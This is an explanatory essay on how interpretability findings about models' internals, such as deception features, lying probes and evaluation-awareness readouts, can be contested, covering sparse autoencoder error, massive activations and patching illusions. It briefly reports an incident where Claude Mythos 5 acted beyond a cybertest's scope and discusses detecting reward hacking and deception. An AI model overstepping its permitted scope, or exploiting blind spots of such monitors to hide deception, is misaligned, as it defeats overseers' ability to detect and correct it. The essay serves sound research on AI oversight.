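# How evidence from inside AI models can be disputed in public

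## Internal findings and the steps at which they can be disputed

Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model does by looking at what happens inside it. A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT converts text into numbers, passes those numbers through a long series of layers, and converts the result back into text. Programmers don't write the steps in between. Training produces them, as billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers look for structure in those numbers, and sometimes they report that a model represents something missing from its output, for instance that a statement is false or that the conversation is a test. An *internal finding* is a claim that rests at least partly on a model's internals. *Behavioural evidence* comes from a model's outputs and actions, and anyone who can read a transcript can inspect it.

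Researchers want internal findings because a model's behaviour can mislead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares testing a model for deceit from the outside to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be useful, but nobody should rely on them. However, readers cannot check an internal finding by reading it. They have to trust a series of methods, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can attack any of them.

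The press has covered findings of this kind. In late 2025 Live Science's *Switching off AI's ability to lie* described an experiment in which researchers turned down certain internal settings in Meta's Llama model, which then described itself as conscious more often. The editors named models from four companies beneath the headline, although the researchers had adjusted only Llama's internals. Futurism's *I'm Sorry, Dave* quoted the researchers' more cautious phrase for these settings, a "set of deception- and roleplay-related features". The Live Science headline and The Jerusalem Post's *AI more likely to claim consciousness when blocked from lying* both mentioned lying but left out role-play.

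A slightly shorter version of such a story would be "researchers found a deception feature active when the model answered". Nearly every word of that sentence needs explaining.

### What researchers measure

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer while processing a piece of text. For example, a model given the words "the sky is green" might compute a list of 4,000 numbers at its twentieth layer. Other words produce a different list. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,000 dimensions.

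A *feature* is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. If the arrows for texts about the Golden Gate Bridge all lean the same way, that direction is a candidate "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and the feature is "active" to the degree that a given arrow leans along it. So "a deception feature was active" strictly means that an arrow leaned in a direction that somebody had labeled "deception". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it. It warns that many of the features researchers extract may not meet the causal requirement.

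Researchers look for directions rather than rely on a model's individual neurons, each of which contributes a single number, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two arrows at right angles, but five arrows spaced evenly around a circle are still easy to tell apart if few are in use at the same time. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more. Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

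A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes an activation *h*, rewrites it as a set of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero, and from those rebuilds an approximate activation *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises bad rebuilding, the second penalises leaning on many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Other versions simply keep the *k* strongest features and discard the rest. A list of 4,000 numbers might come back as 50 active features out of a dictionary of 32,000. Nothing in this procedure names the features. The names come afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they seem to have in common.

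With a *probe*, researchers start instead from a concept, such as lying. They collect cases in which a model answered honestly and cases in which it lied, record the activations, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest version, they subtract one group's average activations from the other's and use the resulting direction as a detector. The probe will pick up whatever separates the groups, so if the lies were longer than the honest answers, it may detect long answers rather than lies.

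Some newer tools describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal representation that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions this.

All these tools only read. To find out whether a pattern does anything, researchers have to interfere with it, and there are three common ways of doing so:

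- *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Amodei gives the example of a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of an internal step for "Texas". To test for that step, a researcher could ask the same question about Oakland, copy the activation at the suspected place into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer moves from Austin to Sacramento.
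- *Steering* means strengthening a feature. Anthropic once turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations that had nothing to do with it.
- *Ablation* means removing a feature. The researcher subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the feature's direction and leaves the rest alone. With the deception feature gone, does the model still give the false answer?

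### From measurement to public claim

For the sentence about the deception feature to mean what a newspaper reader will take it to mean, six things have to be true:

1. The method captures the relevant activity.
2. The pattern is real and not an artefact of the method.
3. The pattern has the meaning that its label gives it.
4. It affects the model's behaviour.
5. Another method or another team would find it.
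6. It bears on the decision at hand.

Researchers have drawn up similar lists for their own use. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing those descriptions, which they treat as hypotheses until tested. Barez and colleagues propose five standards for judging a finding, among them completeness, stability and causal validity. The five don't include whether a finding bears on a decision, which is reasonable because that depends on who is deciding what, but in public it is often the point that matters most.

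A critic can dispute a finding's **coverage** by objecting that the researchers looked at only part of the model. This is true of every current method. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, leave some of each activation unexplained, and researchers call the leftover *dark matter*. The objection is much stronger against a report that no deception was found than against a report that it was. It is usually the wrong objection to the second kind of report, because if a team has found a deception feature and shown that it works, unexplained activity elsewhere does not undo that finding. To illustrate the first kind, Barez and colleagues imagine a search that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds nothing, though the mechanism could be in the other 70%. They want researchers to state what share they examined and to word the claim to match.

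**Artefacts.** A critic can object that the researcher's tool produced the pattern. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat dependence on measurement as a problem that underlies all the others. The outcome of activation patching, for example, can vary with how the researcher altered the comparison text and with the score used to measure the change. At worst, the result is an *interpretability illusion*, an explanation that passes a standard test although the model does not work that way. Researchers can answer the objection with controls, such as training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success shows little about the model.

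**Meaning.** A critic who says "That isn't deception" may be making either of two objections, which people often confuse. One is that the label is wrong because the feature really tracks fiction, role-play, or the word "lie". More texts and better tests can decide that. The other is that no such label could be right, because deceiving requires intentions and a model has none. In Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You*, Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin leans toward this second objection. In her view, what feels like deception is often "just the model trying to produce a response that sounds ...". Experiments alone will not settle that disagreement, since part of it is about what the word "deception" means.

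**Effect.** A critic can accept that a model represents some information but dispute that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues separate information that a model represents from information that later steps of its computation use. A probe can show only that the information is present. Steering and ablation go further, though not as far as people tend to assume. They can show that a behaviour depends on a component but leave open what the component does, just as removing a radio's fuse stops the music without showing what the fuse does. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) make the related complaint that researchers offer good scores on standard tests as support for causal claims without stating the assumptions under which those scores would support them.

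The objection that correlation is not causation is sometimes correct but irrelevant, because nobody has claimed that the signal causes the behavior. If a company only wants an alarm that sounds when a model lies, the signal has to correlate with lying, but it hardly matters whether it causes the lie. Barez and colleagues defend probes on this ground.

**Repeatability.** A critic can object that running the analysis again would give a different result. Training a sparse autoencoder begins from a random starting point, called a *seed*. Ideally, two runs that differ only in seed would find the same features. If they do not, a critic can fairly ask which set of features describes the model. The finding may still hold if it concerns a broader pattern that both runs recovered, rather than a single feature from one run.

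**Relevance.** A critic can accept a finding and still dispute whether it matters to the decision at hand. For example, a regulator may learn little about a product in use from a deception feature that activates on a contrived laboratory prompt. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) makes this type of objection to one of the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. The company reports how often internal readouts show awareness of a test but offers little estimate of how that awareness changes what the model does, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general fault as evidence that answers a different question from the one the claim implies.

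### Who is objecting, and why

A *motivated critic* disputes a finding because of what would follow from accepting it. The critic might be a developer whose release would be delayed, a lobbyist opposing a rule that the finding supports, or a researcher defending a rival method. A sincere methodological critic would raise the same objection whatever the finding had shown. Their written objections can be impossible to tell apart. For example, a company whose chatbot had misled its customers could use Andreas's point about deception word for word in its legal defence.

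The argument would be just as good there. Whether a sparse autoencoder missed half of the relevant activity depends on the autoencoder and the model, not on who points it out. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The mistake is easy to make here because the weaknesses are real and the people who invoke them most loudly may well have something to lose.

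Motive still matters in a more limited way, because it affects which objections people raise and when they stop. A motivated critic looks for weaknesses in an unwelcome finding that they would ignore in a welcome one. One check is whether a company that distrusts probes when they indicate deception also distrusts them when they indicate none. If it does not, its judgement deserves less trust, although its objection may still be correct. Many readers, including most legislators, cannot evaluate an argument about reconstruction error themselves and have to rely on what others tell them. For these readers, a speaker's stake in the outcome is a good reason to ask someone else as well.

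People also have motives to overstate internal findings. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, titled a post *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), where reward hacking means collecting the reward for a task by cheating at it. The summary under the title describes "a clear internal signal" that "accompanies" the cheating. That is a claim about detection, and "know" adds a much bigger claim about what the signal means. The title may only be meant to be catchy, and it has no bearing on whether Goodfire's probes work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially. Those who announce internal findings can gain from being believed, just as their critics can gain from doubt, so it makes little sense to examine the motives of only one side.

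In 2026, AI systems took harmful actions against real people and systems, and developers had to explain why. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that investigations of such incidents "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted" (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). One such investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope. People publicly disputed what Claude believed during that year's incidents. An earlier dispute began with an assurance to governments that the "black box" problem of AI had been solved. Through 2025 and 2026, interpretability researchers also argued publicly about what their methods can deliver, and policymakers who followed the argument may have taken it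 as a sign that the science is unsettled.

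## Unexplained activity: what sparse autoencoders leave out

Critics can put a number on the coverage objection. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder can measure how far each rebuilt activation is from the original, a difference called the *reconstruction error*. A critic who knows nothing else about the model can quote this error and ask why anyone should believe a method that missed a third of what was there. Published figures for what these tools miss range from less than a tenth of a percent to about a third, and two figures that far apart can describe the same dictionary.

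The usual score compares the error with how much the activations vary in the first place. Write *h* for an activation, *ĥ* for the rebuilt version and *h̄* for the average activation. The *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU, is

FVU = (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

An autoencoder that reconstructed every activation perfectly would have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0, and one that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1. *Variance explained* is 1 minus the FVU, and researchers normally give it as a percentage.

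### A dictionary that explains 99.96%

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on ten open models, including Qwen-2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. At that model's middle layer, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. The autoencoder had a dictionary of 14,336 features and could use at most 64 of them for any one activation. After training on five million activations from Wikipedia text, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.00037 on text it had not seen. It therefore explained 99.96% of the variance, which makes its copies of the activations appear nearly perfect.

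In Qwen, 99.888% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction, the *first principal component* (PC1), which is the direction along which the activations vary most. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the *content variance*, and the autoencoder left 33% of it unexplained.

Both figures are correct. Errors along PC1 and errors at right angles to it add up separately, as in Pythagoras's theorem, so if *w*₁ is PC1's share of the variance,

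FVU_total = *w*₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − *w*₁) · FVU_content

The autoencoder rebuilt PC1 almost exactly, so the PC1 term is close to zero. The content term is 0.00037, the product of 1 − *w*₁ (0.00112) and FVU_content (0.33). The headline score is therefore about 0.0004, which understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890 (1/0.00112).

In a village with one billionaire, a surveyor who gets the billionaire's fortune right but everyone else's savings wrong by a third will still get the total wealth almost exactly right.

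A few of the numbers in an activation can be enormous. These *massive activations* are several orders of magnitude larger than typical values and hardly depend on what the text says, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they sit at fixed places in the activation's list of numbers and mostly occur at a text's first token (a word or piece of a word) or at delimiters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) recounts that the same tokens tend to be *attention sinks*. When a language model processes a word, it draws on earlier words in proportions that must add up to 100%, and a sink is an uninformative token that takes whatever share the model doesn't need.

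Variance is calculated from squares, so a value 1,000 times as large as its neighbours can count a million times as much. These huge values occur at only some tokens (in Qwen, fewer than 2%), and the difference between those tokens and the rest makes up most of the variance. The model doesn't work properly without these values, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it is lying.

Delisle and Tan compared the two scores in nine models. Five of them show the range:

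| Model | PC1's share of the variance | Variance explained, headline score | Unexplained outside PC1 | Unexplained outside PC1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

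Qwen's dictionary has the best overall score for variance explained of the nine, and Gemma-2-9B's has the worst, but Qwen's is the worst outside the first principal component (PC1). Someone who used the overall score to decide which findings to trust would have wrongly trusted Qwen's dictionary most.

The correction in the last column is simple. Delisle and Tan subtract PC1 from every activation, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add PC1 back before the rebuilt activation returns to the model. In Qwen this cut the error outside PC1 by a third, and the damage to the model's predictions from running on the copy fell by 44%. In the other eight models the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. The likely reason for the difference is wasted capacity. At tokens with massive activations, the uncorrected autoencoders for Qwen and two other models spent about 63 of their 64 available features on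 PC1. Qwen's spent about 27 of them on it even at ordinary tokens, where the other two spent fewer than three. (The same massive activations also make the features that look most important change from one training run to the next.)

So the correction mostly fixes the score. Between 11% and 28% of the content variance remains unexplained afterwards.

A critic could not fairly quote the factor of 890 against every sparse autoencoder, because many research teams had already dealt with massive activations in some way. Delisle and Tan also checked dictionaries released by other groups. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the headline error. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as large as the headline error, and for Qwen Scope about 99 times. The Qwen Scope ratio fell to about 1.03 when they left out the 0.8%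 of activations with extreme values. Qwen Scope's developers had also left such activations out of training. Anyone quoting a variance figure, for or against a finding, needs to know which dictionary it belongs to and which tokens it covers.

### What the leftover contains

Researchers knew early on that their copies of a model's activity were imperfect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million features, and each explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. They said that their set of features was incomplete.

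Variance only indirectly measures whether the model would still work if the copy replaced its original activations. To test this directly, researchers make that replacement while the model is running and measure how much worse its predictions become. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The copy scored 98.2% on the scale that earlier papers had used. But that scale sets zero at the performance of a model whose activations have all been replaced with zeros, which is so destructive that even a poor copy scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training a model with the same performance would have needed. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

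They also found that their error curves fitted better if they assumed some error would remain however large the dictionary. They weren't sure why, but suggested that activations might contain something besides sparse features, possibly unstructured noise.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines whether the error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned yet. If a dictionary has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the error will contain a piece pointing in the bridge direction whenever the bridge comes up, and the piece will be larger the more the activation leans that way. A linear formula, which only multiplies the numbers in the activation by constants and adds them up, can predict such a piece. A linear formula should therefore predict the error well if the error consists of ordinary unlearned features,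 and fail if it consists of something else.

Engels and colleagues fitted such formulas on 150,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 models and from Llama 3.1, and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, the formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. They call the predictable part *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*.

They then compared dictionaries of different sizes that used about the same number of features at a time. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less total error, but only the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. Larger dictionaries also did badly on the same passages as smaller ones. If this trend continues, no dictionary of this type will ever be large enough to eliminate the error. That is an extrapolation, and at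 some other layers the nonlinear error did shrink a little with size.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error affects the model's performance by giving the model the autoencoder's copy plus one part of the error at a time. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part does affect performance. They also trained new autoencoders on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. The difference is modest but consistent with the rest of their evidence.

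In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used "dark matter" more narrowly, for features too rare for any current dictionary to pick up. A dictionary of 13 million features covered some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed from this that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. If these rare features are ordinary directions, they should show up as linear error, and better dictionaries could in principle find them.

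Training autoencoders on a narrower range of text can find more of these features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 only on medical text, about 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose autoencoders. The unexplained remainder was smaller, and a linear formula predicted less of it, as the account of Engels and colleagues would suggest. An autoencoder that doesn't have to cover subjects like football and tax law has room for more medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

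The features an autoencoder finds can depend on the text chosen to train it. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on general text had no features for refusing a request, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts did. Refusal is among the most conspicuous things a chatbot does, yet a researcher who looked for it using only the first kind of autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no internal representation of it.

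### The poor-copy argument

A critic can argue that a finding may be an artefact of a poor copy. When researchers say that a deception feature was active, they are describing *ĥ*, the autoencoder's copy of the model's activity. If *ĥ* is bad enough to lower GPT-4's performance to that of a model with a tenth of its training, the features in *ĥ* may not be the model's own.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations fairly well from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of them explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, and one of those three found only 3. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 99.9%. When the researchers made some features much more common than others, as they are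 in real text, all four explained 71% of the variance, but their recovery of the true features was limited.

This undermines anyone who defends a feature by citing the dictionary's high score. It gives much less support to a critic who cites a low score, because a dictionary that misses a third of the variance may still have got that particular feature right. Variance explained describes the whole dictionary, so researchers have to test a feature itself to learn about it. The poor-copy argument then depends on how they ran the test.

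Delisle and Tan give an example of a test that the copy ruins. They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they deleted each one from the rebuilt activation. In GPT-2, deleting a single feature could raise perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17%. That looks like an important feature. But consider two features that point partly along PC1, which we can call *v*, and partly in opposite directions along some unrelated line *u*:

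*d*₁ = cos θ · *v* + sin θ · *u*

*d*₂ = cos θ · *v* − sin θ · *u*

When *d*₁ and *d*₂ are added in equal amounts, their *u* parts cancel and leave only *v*. The autoencoder has then rebuilt PC1 correctly, and its training objective does not favour this over using one feature that points along *v*. Deleting *d*₁ removes half of *v* and leaves nothing to cancel the *u* part of *d*₂, which enters the model as an error. The model therefore gets worse, even if neither feature represents anything the model uses.

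To check this, Delisle and Tan took each of the 50 top-ranked features and deleted only the part outside PC1. In four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen, deleting that part alone reproduced 88–100% of the damage. A researcher who had called one of these features crucial to the model would have been describing a quirk of the autoencoder's copy.

They also ran a test that largely escapes the problem. It concerned grammar: whether the model prefers "is" or "are" after a given subject. They took a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and moved the values of five chosen features from one to the other. The edited activation was

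*h*′ = *h* + Σ (*z*ⱼ of the other sentence − *z*ⱼ of this one) · *d*ⱼ

where *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* and *d*ⱼ is its direction. The formula starts from *h*, the real activation, and not from *ĥ*. Everything the autoencoder failed to explain stays where it was, and the only change is in the five features. As a control, they made the same edit using a sentence in which a different noun had changed, which should leave the verb alone.

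When the five features came from the flawed ranking, the edit worked in 0% of cases in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. When features aligned with PC1 were excluded first, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it worked in about 65% of cases either way. Most of these rates are low, and they show that features can pass one test and fail a better one. But where the edit did work, it worked inside the real model, so the quality of the copy is no longer a reason to doubt that the features had that effect.

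The right reply to the poor-copy argument is to ask whether the researchers ran the model on *h* or on *ĥ*. If they edited *h* and had sensible controls, the argument fails. It also fails against most probes, because researchers normally train a probe on the real activations.

### The argument from the remainder

The critic can also argue that whatever matters may be in the activity nobody has explained. Researchers cannot answer this argument with a better experiment on a feature they have already found. Whether they need to answer it depends on the claim being disputed.

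The objection that sparse autoencoders leave some of a model's activity unexplained is much stronger against a report that the model contains no deception than against a report that one feature is present and works. Researchers can demonstrate one feature without explaining the rest of the model's activity, but a report of no deception is a claim about everything in the model, including what the autoencoder leaves out.

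Anthropic's researchers distinguish between a feature's *specificity*, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, and its *sensitivity*, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Claiming that a concept is absent requires sensitivity, which is much harder to measure than the specificity needed to claim that it is present. Researchers can measure specificity by checking whether the texts that activate the feature contain the concept. To measure sensitivity, they need a large collection of texts that contain the concept, including ones the feature missed. Anthropic's team had a language model sort through 160,000 snippets for each of four concepts and still didn't find enough about the Golden Gate Bridge to use. Real cases of a model deceiving someone, with independent proof of the deception, are probably much harder to collect than texts about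 the bridge.

How much a clean search should reassure us depends heavily on its sensitivity, the share of deceptive models it catches. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that a search catches 60% of those and never raises a false alarm. It flags 60 models and clears 940, of which 40 are deceptive. A cleared model then has about a 4% chance of being deceptive, down from 10%. If the search caught 95%, the chance would be about 0.6%. Nobody has measured this sensitivity for deception. The 60% comes from O'Neill and colleagues' account of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which had features for roughly that share of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked.

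Variance measures how large a signal is, not how much it matters, so 33% unexplained variance does not mean a 33% chance of missing deception. Both sides of a dispute can make the mistake of equating the two. A dictionary with mediocre scores may well capture deception if its signal is strong and occurs often in the training text, while even a dictionary with excellent scores may miss it if the signal is faint and rare. A developer who wants to claim that deception is absent has to show that the search finds it in models where somebody planted it on purpose, and that the planted kind resembles the kind people are worried about.

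Unexplained activity can also undermine claims of presence. Suppose a deception feature raises a model's score for a false answer by 2 points, while something in the unexplained part lowers it by 3. Removing the feature would still lower the score by 2 points, so the feature does push towards the false answer. But the net push is away from that answer, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model tends to give it when the feature is active. Running the experiment on *ĥ* would discard the opposing 3 points with the rest of the error, and the model might then lie in a way that it never does in use.

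A critic who says that an unseen component might cancel a feature's effect has not shown that one does. But the possibility is a good reason to be careful about extending a finding to untested prompts, where an opposing component could be active even if it was absent in the experiment. Behavioural evidence can rule out cancellation in a particular case, because if the feature is active and the model also gives the false answer, nothing has cancelled the effect.

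Unexplained activity matters most when a claim that a model contains one thing becomes, without anyone remarking on it, a claim that it doesn't contain another. For example, a company might find a deception feature, show that it affects the model's behavior, remove it, and announce that the model no longer deceives. Even if the finding is solid, the announcement assumes that the model had no other way to deceive, and the company can't know that without knowing what is in the activity it hasn't explained. The claim "this feature is why the model lied" has the same problem if it means that nothing else contributed.

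## Interpretability illusions: false explanations that pass the tests

Editing a model's real activations, rather than an autoencoder's copy of them, answers the poor-copy argument, but the edit can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along one direction can change the model's answer exactly as the researcher predicted, even if the model doesn't use that direction to reach its answer without the edit.

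### A patch that creates its own effect

Ordinary activation patching copies a whole activation from one run into another. Makelov and colleagues studied a finer version that copies only the part lying along one direction. Write *a* and *b* for the activations in runs A and B, and *v* for a direction of length 1. Patching A into B along *v* gives

*b*′ = *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*

Here *v*·*a* is the component of *a* along *v*. The formula replaces *b*'s component along *v* with *a*'s and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged.

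A false explanation can pass the test when *v* combines a *disconnected* direction with a *dormant* one. A disconnected direction varies with the input, but no later part of the model uses it. A dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it barely changes with the input. Neither can explain why the model answers differently in runs A and B.

An activation of two numbers is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose that later parts of the model ignore the first number and output the second. Run A has the activation (1, 0) and run B has (−1, 0). A researcher patches A into B along *v* = (1, 1)/√2:

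*v*·*a* − *v*·*b* = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2

*b*′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs. Because the runs differ in a number that the model does not use, the patch has changed the other number to a value that neither run produced. Patching either number alone would have left the output at 0, and so would copying all of A's activation into B.

Makelov and colleagues' own example adds a third number. Their tiny network turns an input *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals *x*. If run A has input 1 and run B has input −1, patching along the same mixed direction changes run B's (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the answer for run A. Anyone who looked only at the output would think that the first two numbers carry the input to the output, but without patching only the third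 does.

### The illusion in GPT-2

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some components in the middle of the model register whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this information to pick the other name. An *MLP layer*, a component that processes the activation at each word separately, sits between these two groups. The same research had found that this layer contributed very little to the task.

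Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to maximize the intended effect of patching along it. They ran it inside the MLP layer and in the *residual stream*, the running total that every component reads from and adds to. They scored each patch by how much of the model's preference for the right name it removed, measured in log-odds. A score of 0% means no effect, and a score above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

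| What they patched | MLP layer: preference removed | MLP layer: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

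Two checks suggest that the direction in the MLP layer is illusory, even though it removes nearly half of the model's preference. The layer computes 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole layer's activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. The same two checks changed little for the direction in the residual stream. The same search produced both directions, so a successful search does not show whether a direction is sound or illusory.

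Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, so the result in the MLP layer did not come from memorised examples. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

Makelov and colleagues found a more extreme version of the illusion when they tested a larger GPT-2 model on facts. By patching along one direction, they made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. This helps to explain a result other researchers had noticed with ROME, a technique that overwrites a fact by slightly changing one layer's weights. ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.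 Makelov and colleagues showed that patching-style edits along one direction closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35, and that these too depend on the disconnected part. So an edit can succeed by activating a dormant route through the model. If a company changed the weights in one layer and its model stopped lying, that would not show that the lying had come from that layer.

### The reply from the method's developers

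In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They had developed distributed alignment search, so they had an interest in defending it, but their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They return to the tiny network and take the direction that carries the signal, the third number. Even this direction has a disconnected part, because the output stays the same if the second number rises by 1 while the third falls by 2. Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch an input of 5 into a run whose input was 1. The output rises only to 1.8, compared with 5 when they patch the full direction. Because only 20% of the effect remains, the test makes a sound direction look like an illusion.

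This example is weaker than it seems. After the removal, the remaining direction is shorter than 1, but the patching formula assumes a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the direction to that length brings the output back to 5. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it actually makes the loss smaller.) However, the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output number and every direction therefore has the same connected part once rescaled. A network this small can't be used to tell whether the test works. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that a direction the model really uses may be partly disconnected. Finding a disconnected part therefore does not prove an illusion, and it is more important to measure how much of the effect depends on that part.

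They also think the effect in the MLP layer was too small to need explaining. The patch flipped 4.2% of answers, compared with around 85% in their own work. The log-odds score can make a patch look more effective than it is, since moving the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the model's preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would together reliably flip the answer. I find both points reasonable. They concern different claims, since a patch that shifts the odds is evidence that the patched signal influences the answer, but doesn't show that the signal decides it.

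The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction trained on one example can simply reproduce that example's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, patching the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and patching the MLP layer flipped 4%, close to the original figures. Both groups expect directions like the one in the MLP layer to be common. Each group also thanks members of the other for comments on a draft.

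The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation should include. Wu and colleagues regard a route that the model could use as part of its causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe the routes it normally uses. They admit that they have no definition of the "true" explanation, and that the layer might contain two real signals that usually cancel out. They consider this unlikely because exact cancellation would be a coincidence and the effect appears even with random weights.

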